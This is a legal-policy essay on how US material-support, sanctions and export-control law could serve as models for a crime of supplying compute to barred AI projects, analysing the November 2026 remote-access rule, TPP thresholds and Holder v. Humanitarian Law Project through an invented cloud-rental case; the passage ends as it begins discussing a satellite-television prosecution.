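# Material-support and sanctions laws as models for a crime of supplying compute

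## What is a crime of supplying compute, and which laws could it copy?

A crime of supplying compute would punish companies and individuals for providing processing power, or compute, to an illegal AI project. Developers use compute to train a model, which means setting its internal parameters by running it over large amounts of data, and to run the model afterwards. They buy specialized chips or rent them remotely from the companies that own them.

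The idea belongs to a wider set of proposals for stopping or capping AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training. That limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the paper's figures. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. A "barred AI project" is a developer or training effort that such a law or treaty forbids others to supply. The category is still hypothetical, but the United States has long punished those who supply terrorists, sanctioned governments and foreign weapons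 programs, and those laws are the natural models for a new offense.

### Who supplies compute, and what suppliers can see

For most AI chips, a company such as Nvidia designs the chip and a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes it. A chip seller delivers the chips directly or through distributors. A data-center operator provides the building, electricity, cooling and network connections. A cloud provider rents out the chips by the second, hour or month, and a reseller buys some of that capacity and sells it to its own customers. One company often fills several of these roles. For example, Amazon, Microsoft and Google run data centers, rent out chips and develop AI.

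A chip seller knows the buyer, the quantity and the delivery address, but learns little after delivery. Egan and Heim (2023) wrote in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that nobody can recall an exported chip or control its later use, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. A data-center operator that only houses other companies' machines controls physical access and measures their power use. Power readings are limited evidence of AI training, since *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a decoy load can produce the same power trace without training a model.

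Cloud providers have the fullest view. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) categorizes the data that providers hold, based on interviews and published privacy policies.

| Data | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing: type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
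| Cluster readings: power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine readings: how busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers collect it | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload: code, training data, settings | No, by design | The provider cannot normally inspect it |

A provider therefore has good information about how much compute a customer used, but much less about what the customer did with it. The provider can use billing data to work out the largest training run the customer could have completed, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time in use and the share of peak speed achieved. Heim and colleagues calculate that about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed perform roughly 10²⁶ operations. A customer can hide a run of that size by splitting it among several providers,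 so that each has only part of the evidence.

Technical monitoring can help a supplier learn what its chips are being used for. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used routine chip readings to distinguish training from other work with 98 percent accuracy, though accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases. These readings don't identify whose model is being trained. When compute is sold through a reseller, the reseller may be the only supplier that has dealt with the end customer, while the cloud provider holds the usage data. Each then has only half of the information a prosecutor would want in order to prove that it knew who was using the compute and for what.

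### Why a ban on a project needs a rule for its suppliers

If a ban applied only to developers, the state might be unable to find or reach the people it covered. A banned project can operate abroad, use shell companies or accept the risk, and if a conviction comes after training has finished, the model still exists. The project's suppliers are easier to identify. Large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialized chips, a few companies make and operate most of them, and officials can count the chips. Suppliers can also stop a project while it is under way. Heim and colleagues point out that cloud providers already routinely cut off individual accounts.

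If the law doesn't require a compute provider to question a customer it suspects, the provider has a commercial reason not to. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which the government revoked in January 2025, partly addressed this by directing that providers report foreign customers who trained very large models. It did not explicitly authorize the government to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be misused. Egan and Heim proposed that compute providers check their customers, but a duty to identify customers would not itself make it a crime to supply them.

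A supplier offense would leave gaps. Some leading AI companies own their data centers, so their only outside suppliers are the chip seller and perhaps the landlord, and the chips may have arrived years before anyone barred the project. Egan and Heim suggest treating large in-house compute as a form of provision for record-keeping purposes, but this adds little in criminal law because the ban on the project already covers a developer that supplies itself. Better algorithms are a harder problem, because if a dangerous model needs less compute each year, more suppliers can serve a barred project and each sale looks more ordinary. Scher and colleagues accept this, and their draft restricts research into algorithms as well as the scale of training.

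As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have made it a crime to supply compute to a barred AI project. The nearest American proposal is the Sanders–Casar bill. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI for what tomorrow's AI might do* (2026), it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six listed traits. Renting out chips is not obviously any of those four acts. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes penalties of up to 20 years in prison for attempts to "violate or circumvent" the ban. A prosecutor might try to charge a knowing supplier under "circumvent," but that word is general, and relying on it would be a poor substitute for an offense written to cover suppliers.

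Draft treaties come closer in substance. *Article VIII* of a model agreement on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about AI extinction risk, would forbid parties to assist banned research by funding it, hosting it or "providing controlled tools or chips". The parties are states, so a cloud company could be prosecuted only after its own government had made such assistance a crime in domestic law and decided what a company must have known to be guilty.

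### An invented example

In an invented case, a US cloud company rents 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a Malaysian data center to a Singapore reseller. The reseller passes the capacity to a shell company acting for a barred AI project. The price is $10 million, billed in ten invoices of $1 million each. The question is which of four parties are guilty: the cloud company, the data-center operator, the reseller or the shell company. Nvidia, which sold the chips to the cloud company before the rental began, is not one of the four.

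Whether this rental counts as large depends on the rule. By the ratio that Heim and colleagues give, 2,000 H100s would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 27 days, but would need more than seven years to reach 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the $10 million pays for about 104 days, enough for roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1.

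US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. The H100's TPP is 989 times 16, or 15,824.

### The parts of a crime

Lawyers divide most offenses into an act, a mental state and a set of circumstances. The act here is providing compute. The circumstances are the facts that make an ordinary sale criminal, above all that the customer is a barred project or is acting for one. In the invented case, every supplier provided compute that a barred project used, so the act and the circumstances are present for all of them, and guilt depends on each supplier's mental state.

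American law recognizes several, listed below roughly from the easiest for a prosecutor to prove to the hardest. The cloud company is the example.

- Strict liability: the company is liable because it supplied the project, whatever it believed and however careful it was.
- Negligence: a reasonable company in its position would have discovered who the customer was.
- Recklessness: the company was aware of a substantial risk that the customer was fronting for a barred project, and went ahead.
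- Willful blindness: the company believed this was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Courts generally treat this as equivalent to knowledge.
- Knowledge: the company was aware that the compute was going to a barred project. Under US export rules, awareness of a high probability also counts.
- Willfulness: the company also knew that the supply was unlawful, though it need not have known which law forbade it.

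Unlike the earlier steps, which concern the facts, the step from knowledge to willfulness concerns whether the supplier knew its conduct was illegal. A sales manager who knew who the customer was but believed the rental was legal would have knowledge without willfulness. Legislators can also require different mental states for different parts of one offense, for example knowledge that the company was providing compute but only recklessness about the customer's identity. Reason reports that the criminal penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill apply to reckless violations. If a supplier offense followed that pattern, a cloud company that noticed warning signs and kept providing compute could be guilty without learning which project it was supplying.

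Legislators have less freedom to impose strict liability, which requires no guilty mind. *Terrorist Material Support* (Doyle, 2023), an overview for the Congressional Research Service, traces the usual requirement of a guilty mind to *Morissette v. United States* (1952), in which the Supreme Court described crime as generally the meeting of "an evil-meaning mind with an evil-doing hand". Strict-liability crimes developed as an exception, mostly for regulatory offenses punished by fines or short jail terms. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Court held that a severe penalty is a sign that Congress did not mean to drop the mental element, at least where a defendant might otherwise be convicted for knowingly doing something traditionally lawful. Renting out servers is ordinary, lawful business, so a statute that threatened cloud companies' staff with long prison terms but did not mention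 knowledge would give courts reason to read a knowledge requirement into it.

Nearly every supplier of compute is a company, and federal law generally holds a corporation criminally liable for what its employees and agents do within the scope of their work and for its benefit.

### Three bodies of law to copy

The material-support statutes are two federal terrorism laws that share a definition of support. Since 2004, that definition has covered any property or service except medicine and religious materials. Section 2339A of the federal criminal code, from 1994, punishes anyone who provides support knowing or intending that it will be used for one of a list of terrorist crimes. This conduct-based offense carries up to 15 years in prison, or life if someone dies. Section 2339B, from 1996, punishes anyone who knowingly provides support to a foreign terrorist organization on an official government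 list, whatever the support is for. The supplier must know either that the organization is on the list or that it engages in terrorism. This designation-based offense carries up to 20 years. According to Doyle, Congress reasoned that resources are fungible, so a donation to a group's clinic frees other money for its attacks. The Supreme Court upheld section 2339B, as applied to the challengers before it, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010).

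Sanctions rest mostly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Once the president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, he or she may freeze property and forbid dealings with named people, companies or governments. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the lists and imposes civil penalties on a strict-liability basis, while criminal conviction requires willfulness. The same conduct can therefore lead to a fine or to prison, depending on what the supplier knew. The 2023 executive order already relied on IEEPA to demand that cloud providers report foreign customers. Because IEEPA requires a foreign threat, it is hard to use against a barred project run by Americans at home.

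Export controls start with the item being sold. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, a seller may need a license because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) helps decide whether it is controlled. These rules developed around physical shipments, but in November 2026 BIS (2026) extended them to some remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) lists Malaysia and Singapore among the destinations with new license requirements. The remote-access rule depends on where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters, not on whether any law has barred the customer's AI project. It would ordinarily not cover a developer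 in Ohio that rents chips in Ohio, however dangerous the developer's model.

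## What does US law already forbid those who rent out compute?

For most of the history of cloud computing, US export law let companies rent computing power to foreign customers who would have needed a license to buy the same machines. BIS has narrowed what companies may rent out since May 2025, first through guidance and then, in November 2026, through a binding rule. Neither makes renting out compute a crime in itself.

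### Why remote computing was not an export

Export controls apply to items, meaning goods, software and technical information. A customer who logs in to a remote server gets the results of a calculation, but the server does not move. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion (a written interpretation of its rules) concluding that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud, and it took the same position in 2014. The law firm Wiley, which recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), adds that BIS took a similar view of hosted software. A foreign customer could run a program on an American server if the customer could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

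The opinions became more important in October 2022, when BIS began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in the United States or another country. In January 2026, Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) noted that BIS still did not consider cloud services to be exports.

### Guidance on weapons work and Chinese subsidiaries

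In May 2025, BIS warned that some of these rentals might need a license after all. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concerns AI models meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, where the training is for a company headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5". That group is the EAR's list of countries under US arms embargoes. It has more than 20 members, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS described three situations that may require a license:

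- A company exports chips to a cloud or data-center provider, knowing that the provider will use them for such training.
- The chips are already in a provider's hands abroad, and their user or purpose changes, with knowledge that the new use will be such training.
- A "US person", which includes American companies, provides any support or performs any contract or service, knowing that this will or may assist such training.

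The control on support by US persons is the closest thing in current law to a crime of supplying compute. It applies to any amount of compute, even if no chip moves, and whether the data center is in Virginia or Malaysia. But the supplier must know both where the customer has its headquarters and that the model is meant for weapons or military intelligence. A cloud provider can ask about headquarters, but it normally cannot see the workload, so it will rarely learn of a model's military purpose unless somebody tells it. The policy statement does not cover a company that trains a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

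BIS also warned that it might add foreign companies that do such training to the Entity List, even if they had broken no rules. Exporters need a license to supply the foreign parties on that list, so a foreign cloud company could lose its supply of American chips without a trial or a finding of guilt.

The guidance of May 2026 dealt with buying chips rather than renting them. Since November 17, 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. This requirement covered a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, for example. In January 2025, the Biden administration moved the requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new system, and exporters asked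 whether they could now sell to Chinese subsidiaries abroad without a license. BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they could not.

The same guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers to keep using chips they already had, until further notice. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) applies this to data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that BIS did not define the term. A criminal statute could hardly leave it undefined, because the operators with most reason to worry could not tell whether they were safe.

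### The remote-access rule

The interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, to issue the rule without first asking for public comment. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so details may change.

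The central provision is a new section of the EAR, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24. It requires a company to get a license to export advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will be used in a data center that provides a significant amount of compute, directly or indirectly, to or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The same requirement applies to reexporting the chips from one foreign country to another and to transferring them within a foreign country. BIS reviews applications case by case.

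Morrison Foerster explains that the exporter's knowledge is judged at the time of the transaction. The test is met only if the exporter knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the chips are going to a data center, that the data center will provide compute above the threshold, and that the customer has the relevant headquarters or parent. A chip seller that could not have foreseen a Chinese tenant needs no license for the sale. But BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns or controls them.

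The headquarters test applies wherever a customer operates, and the words "indirectly" and "for" cover rentals made through intermediaries. If the barred project in the invented example had its headquarters in Shanghai, the rule would still cover the rental despite the Singapore reseller and the shell company, but they would make it harder to show that the cloud company knew who its customer was.

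The rule also applies after the original export. If a data center abroad starts with permitted customers and later provides compute above the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer. Whoever makes that transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, needs a license, even if they had no role in the original sale. In the invented example, the requirement could cover the cloud company that owns the chips and perhaps the company that runs the building. The reseller neither owns nor holds the chips, so it would need a license only if passing on access counts as making the transfer.

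Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which suggests they would lose access to new chips rather than be prosecuted. The grace period is long compared with the time AI training takes. If the 104-day rental in the invented example had begun on November 1, 2026, it would have ended on February 13, four days before the deadline.

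BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat. Unlike the rest of the test, this exception depends on the customer's workload. The same chips can run a recommender and later train a language model, so a cloud provider that does not inspect workloads would have to rely largely on the customer's word.

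Suppliers cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into foreign-made servers. The EAR often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply if someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The American cloud company could therefore keep sending chips to its Malaysian data center without a license, while the Singapore reseller would need one to receive chips. Section 744.24 would then be the main restriction on whom the cloud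 company served.

### How many chips cross the threshold?

A significant amount of compute means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP. One H100 has a TPP of about 15,824, so it takes 759 of them to exceed the limit, give or take one depending on how the chip's published speed is rounded. Customers reach the limit with fewer chips if the chips are faster. The 2,000 H100s in the invented example add up to 31,648,000, more than two and a half times the limit.

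TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work, not how much work they do in total. By the ratio that Heim and colleagues give, 759 H100s need about 71 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty described earlier. A Chinese customer that rents 700 stays below the TPP threshold however long it keeps them, even though it passes 10²⁴ operations after about 77 days. A customer that rents 2,000 for a week exceeds the threshold but stays well below the treaty limit. TPP is more practical for suppliers because they can calculate it before signing a contract, whereas the size of a training run depends on what the customer does later.

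To make it harder to split a rental, the rule adds together the chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Chips at sites without such a link are apparently counted separately, and Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

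It is less clear how to count several customers in one data center. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to compute for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". If unrelated customers count together, two Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would put a data center over the limit, but if each counts alone, neither would exceed it. Morrison Foerster identifies the aggregation method as a key subject for public comment.

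### What the rule leaves uncovered

Section 744.24 controls the hardware, and the rental matters as evidence of what the hardware is for. A supplier breaks the rule by exporting or transferring chips without a required license. Doing so willfully is a crime, and less serious cases can bring civil penalties. A statute written for compute would instead prohibit providing the processing power. Wiley therefore concludes that the new rule narrows the position BIS took in 2009 and 2014 without overturning it.

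This difference matters when a supplier learns the truth about a customer after the rental has begun. Suppose the cloud company discovers on day 50 that its customer is a front for a Shanghai project. The chips have not moved since day one, and their user and use are the same, but the rule depends on what the company knew at the time of the transfer. BIS does forbid anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred, so the company would have to stop if, for instance, the reseller had broken the rule by arranging the deal. If nobody had broken the rule, it is less clear that the company would have to stop. An offense of knowingly providing compute would apply from day 50 onward.

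The table applies § 744.24 to variations on the invented example, assuming the cloud company knows all the facts from the start.

| Customer and chips | License needed under § 744.24? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai project, 2,000 H100s in Malaysia | Yes | Chinese headquarters, 31.6 million TPP |
| London project with a Chinese ultimate parent, same chips | Yes | The parent's headquarters count |
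| London project with no such parent, same chips | No | No link to Macau or a D:5 country |
| Shanghai project, 700 H100s in Malaysia | No | 11.1 million TPP |
| Shanghai project, 1,400 H100s split equally between two unlinked data centers | No | 11.1 million TPP at each |
| Shanghai project, 2,000 H100s that have never left Virginia | No | No export, and no transfer within a foreign country |
| Shanghai online shop, 2,000 H100s used only for recommendations | No | Recommender exception |

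The rule does not cover the Virginia case because an export has to leave the United States, and the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country. BIS itself says the rule is about computing power in foreign data centers. The 2025 guidance on support by US persons would still apply in Virginia, but only if the cloud company knew that the model was meant for weapons or military intelligence.

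The London case is the more serious gap for anyone who wants to stop a barred AI project. A legislature could not close it by lowering the TPP threshold, because the rule would still depend on where the customer is headquartered.

### Were earlier rentals lawful?

Lawyers disagree about the legal status of data centers that served Chinese companies before November 2026. The law firm Wiley says that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing remote access to users in places where exporting the hardware would have required a license. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Morrison Foerster reports that the rule also makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments.

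The dispute may depend on the meaning of "for". Since 2023, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips that are *for* a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country. If a Malaysian operator bought 2,000 chips to serve a single Chinese tenant, BIS could argue that the chips were for the tenant, even though the operator owned them. The advisory opinions would only partly help the operator, since they concerned the service of computing, not the shipment of chips to the data center. The operator could reply that this reading makes the opinions almost useless for AI, because every rental needs hardware that someone shipped. It could add that BIS would have had little need for § 744.24 if the older rule already covered the case.

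The operator's argument seems the stronger one for an ordinary data center with many customers, but weaker for a site built for one Chinese company. In either case, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that an operator knew its conduct was unlawful while BIS's published opinions suggested it was lawful. A new supplier offense would raise the same problem for contracts already in force when it took effect, unless the statute dealt with them expressly.

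### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control the rental itself. The bill, sponsored by Representative Michael Lawler, passed the House 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. It would add "remote access" to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act covers, alongside exports, reexports and transfers, so BIS could require licenses for it and impose penalties. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says the power would depend on a determination that use of the remotely accessed item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

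The House text defines remote access as access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis" to an item under US jurisdiction. Criminal statutes use mental states like these, but the bill attaches them to the access, and the person who gains access is the customer. If Congress wanted to cover a cloud company that was careless about its customers, it could have said so more directly. Under this definition, it is open to dispute whether the relevant negligence is the customer's or the company's.

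The bill would matter most for rentals that involve no foreign shipment, such as the Shanghai project's use of chips in Virginia. It could also reach the London project, since Latham & Watkins (2026) describe it as covering access by foreign persons generally. A Senate version from December 2025, S. 3519, may be narrower, since LegiPlex's summary of the *Remote Access Security Act* refers to "foreign persons of concern". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls on China, argued in June that Chinese-controlled companies were already using American chips through cloud platforms and that controls on physical chips could not stop them. The November rule has since addressed part of that concern without new legislation. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the House bill as being in the Senate Banking Committee, and it does not appear to have become law.

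Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on June 26, 2026, according to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). As introduced, the bill calls for know-your-customer rules under which American cloud companies would determine whether specified foreign entities are using data centers in the United States to train AI models. Gottheimer said it would give companies the legal clarity to report misuse, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). The bill had no number at the end of June and does not appear to have advanced since.

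The two bills would work better together. Customer checks would give a cloud company in Virginia the knowledge that a prosecutor must prove it had, and the Remote Access Security Act could make it unlawful to keep serving a Chinese developer without a license. Both bills concern foreign customers, so neither would cover an American project that rented chips from an American cloud company.

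## What counts as providing a resource to a barred group?

Export controls depend heavily on where chips are and who receives them. The material-support statutes cover almost any property or service that someone provides to a terrorist group, so prosecutors do not have to show that anything crossed a border.

### Where compute fits in the definition

Section 2339A(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines "material support or resources" as "any property, tangible or intangible, or service". It lists examples including money, lodging, training, expert advice, communications equipment, facilities, weapons, personnel and transportation. Before December 2004, the list was the whole definition and ended with "other physical assets". Doyle explains that Congress then made the listed items examples of a broader category.

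The change matters for rented compute because a customer who logs in to a remote chip receives no physical asset. Under the old wording, a prosecutor would have had to argue that the rental provided a "facility" or "communications equipment". Now it is enough that the rental is a service. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court majority gave "service" its ordinary meaning, quoting a dictionary that includes work someone else commands or pays for. A cloud provider that runs a customer's jobs for a fee does this kind of work.

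Other forms of supply fall under other parts of the definition. Chips that a company sells outright are tangible property, and space in a data center is a facility. An engineer who tunes a customer's cluster gives "expert advice or assistance", which the statute defines as advice derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge. A company that trained an AI model for a terrorist group would be providing a service, but not "training", because that word refers to teaching people a specific skill.

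The category of support can affect the legal outcome. Under the U.S. Code's *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, the secretary of state can approve providing advice, teaching or personnel to a listed group, but cannot approve renting it servers.

The definition sets no minimum amount, and "material" does not mean "substantial", so one hour on one chip would count. Office furniture would count too, so a legislature that copied the definition for barred AI projects would make it a crime to knowingly sell them desks. To stop only the supply of compute, the legislature would need a narrower definition and probably a threshold, such as the 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP in the November 2026 export rule.

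### Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project

The leading case on the limits of material support concerned teaching and political advocacy. In 1997, the secretary of state designated 30 foreign terrorist organizations. They included the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), founded to create a Kurdish state in southeastern Turkey, and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), founded to create a Tamil state in Sri Lanka. Both groups had killed many people and also did political and humanitarian work.

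Two US citizens and six American organizations sued in 1998 because they wanted to support the peaceful work of the PKK and the LTTE but feared prosecution. The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights organization, and its president, Ralph Fertig, planned to teach PKK members how to resolve disputes through international law and how to petition the United Nations for relief. A Tamil physician and five nonprofits planned to help the LTTE claim tsunami aid and negotiate peace, but the LTTE's military defeat made those plans moot before the Court ruled. The plaintiffs also wanted to advocate politically for Kurds in Turkey and Tamils in Sri Lanka.

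The plaintiffs argued that "training", "expert advice or assistance", "service" and "personnel" were too vague to tell them what was illegal, but all nine justices disagreed. The majority asked only whether the terms were clear when applied to what the plaintiffs planned to do, not to hypothetical cases such as a geography lesson. Teaching someone to use international law plainly imparts a specific skill, so it counts as "training". By the same reasoning, a cloud company that knowingly rented 2,000 H100s to a listed AI project could not escape conviction by arguing that the law is unclear about free trial accounts.

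The justices divided over whether the statute violated the right to free speech. The government argued that the statute regulated conduct and affected speech only incidentally. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, disagreed. He reasoned that the statute covered teaching a specific skill but not sharing general knowledge, so the plaintiffs' guilt would depend on what they said. The majority therefore applied a more demanding test than the Court uses for laws regulating conduct, but still upheld the statute.

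The majority mainly argued that help for a group's peaceful activities can still lead to violence. Such help frees other resources that the group can spend on attacks, and it gives the group legitimacy, which makes it easier to recruit members and raise money. A group might also misuse the lessons, for example by opening peace talks to gain time to recover from a setback. American help could also damage relations with allies such as Turkey, which was fighting the PKK. The majority gave weight to the judgment of Congress and the State Department on these points and did not require proof that the plaintiffs' teaching would contribute to an attack.

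The majority also stressed that the statute leaves people free to join a listed group, praise it and campaign for its goals. The offense covers support given to the group, in coordination with it or under its direction, but not independent advocacy. The majority rejected the plaintiffs' freedom-of-association claim largely because the statute does not punish membership.

Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor. He argued that the government had no evidence that teaching the PKK to petition the United Nations would free resources for violence. He thought the legitimacy argument had no natural limit, since independent praise, which the statute allows, may do more for a group's reputation than a private lesson. Earlier decisions had protected people who joined the Communist Party for its peaceful aims, even though their membership could also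 have made the party look more legitimate. Breyer would have let the government punish this kind of speech and association only if the defendant knew or intended that it would help the group's terrorism.

A company that rents out chips would find little support even in Breyer's dissent. He contrasted political teaching with "donations of money, food, or computer training", which he accepted as interchangeable with other resources. He also mentioned computer programming as a service that a group could divert to terrorism. Supplying compute is much more like those examples than like teaching international law.

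### Does harmless computing free chips for barred work?

Suppose a barred AI project owns 2,000 H100s. It uses 1,000 to run a weather-forecasting service and 1,000 to train a forbidden model. By the ratio Heim and colleagues give, the training needs 54 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty. A cloud company then rents the project another 1,000 H100s under a contract that allows only weather forecasting. The project moves the forecasting to the rented chips, trains on all 2,000 of its own and reaches the limit in 27 days. The rental halved the training time even though the rented chips ran only weather forecasts.

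If the cloud company donated the chips, it would also save the project about $1.3 million over the 27 days, at the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Congress was worried about this effect when it passed section 2339B. But a project that pays full price saves no money, so the rental helps it only by providing chips it could not easily have obtained elsewhere. If many other companies would have rented it the same chips, one company's refusal would change little. A ban on all suppliers is meant to remove those alternatives, so each violation matters more as more suppliers comply.

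Compute is less interchangeable than money. Unused chip time, unlike money, can't be saved for later. Moving work that runs on ordinary processors, such as payroll or email, to a cloud provider frees no AI chips. The rental may also free no chips if the project owns none or would otherwise have dropped the weather service. Even freed chips are of little use for a large training run unless they have fast connections to one another.

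However, a contract that limits the customer to harmless work is weak protection, because the customer can easily switch the rented chips to training. The recommender exception in the export rule has the same weakness.

The case for a complete ban on supply is strong for large clusters of AI chips but weak for email hosting. Congress would also need evidence about AI companies, and could not simply reuse its findings about terrorists. The Supreme Court treated whether terrorist groups separate their peaceful and violent work as an empirical question, and relied on findings that they do not. An AI company with audited accounts and separate clusters might be able to show that it keeps its permitted and prohibited work separate. Congress could still decide that checking such claims would be too slow or unreliable.

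The legitimacy argument is weaker for compute. A public partnership with a famous cloud company might help a barred project attract investors and staff, but an ordinary customer account adds almost nothing to its reputation. The argument about allies would be stronger if a treaty barred the project, because the treaty's other parties would object to American companies supplying it.

### Is supplying compute a form of speech?

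A cloud company communicates no message by renting out chips, and its guilt would not depend on anything it said. The majority in *Holder* noted that material support "most often does not take the form of speech at all". A ban on supplying compute would therefore probably face, at most, the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a protester who burned his draft card. Under that test, courts can uphold a law that restricts conduct regardless of its message if the law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

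The customer has a better free-speech argument than the supplier. Developers choose the data and goals that shape a model, and many models produce text for the public. A developer could compare chips to a newspaper's printing presses and argue that a ban on supplying chips restricts what it can publish. But a training run does not convey anything to an audience, and a limit of 10²⁴ operations applies regardless of what the finished model would output. The question is unsettled, but a limit on computing power is much easier to defend than a rule that bars projects because of the opinions in their models' output.

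If the supplier offense covered every service, a barred project could not find a company to host its website, where it might be arguing against the law that barred it. That would burden speech without doing much to prevent training. Limiting the offense to supplying large amounts of AI computing would avoid most of this problem.

Technical advice is harder to separate from speech. If an engineer explains to a barred project how to keep a training run stable, guilt would depend on what the engineer said, as it would have for the plaintiffs in *Holder*. A legislature could punish supplying chips but not giving advice. That law would be easier to defend, but it would let experts help a project use chips it already has.

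*Holder* is also an uncertain precedent for American projects. The majority said that it did "not suggest that Congress could extend the same prohibition" to domestic organizations. Several of its reasons, including the reaction of allies and courts' deference to the government in foreign affairs, would not apply to a developer in Ohio that rents chips in Ohio. But the majority was discussing speech, and a ban on renting out chips would not need the same justification. The Communist Party cases that Breyer cited also protected membership, not commercial supply. Congress could probably forbid companies to supply compute to a barred American project, but *Holder* does not establish that it could, and banning technical advice to the project would be much riskier legally.

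### The prosecution of a satellite company

The closest prosecution over infrastructure concerned satellite television. Javed Iqbal and Saleh Elahwal ran HDTV Limited, a Brooklyn company that sold subscriptions to pornography, church programs and Arabic-language channels, according to The New York Sun's *First Amendment Defense Is Pursued in Hezbollah TV Case*. HDTV also provided satellite services to Al-Manar, Hezbollah's television station. The US has listed Hezbollah, a Lebanese group, as a terrorist organization since 1997.

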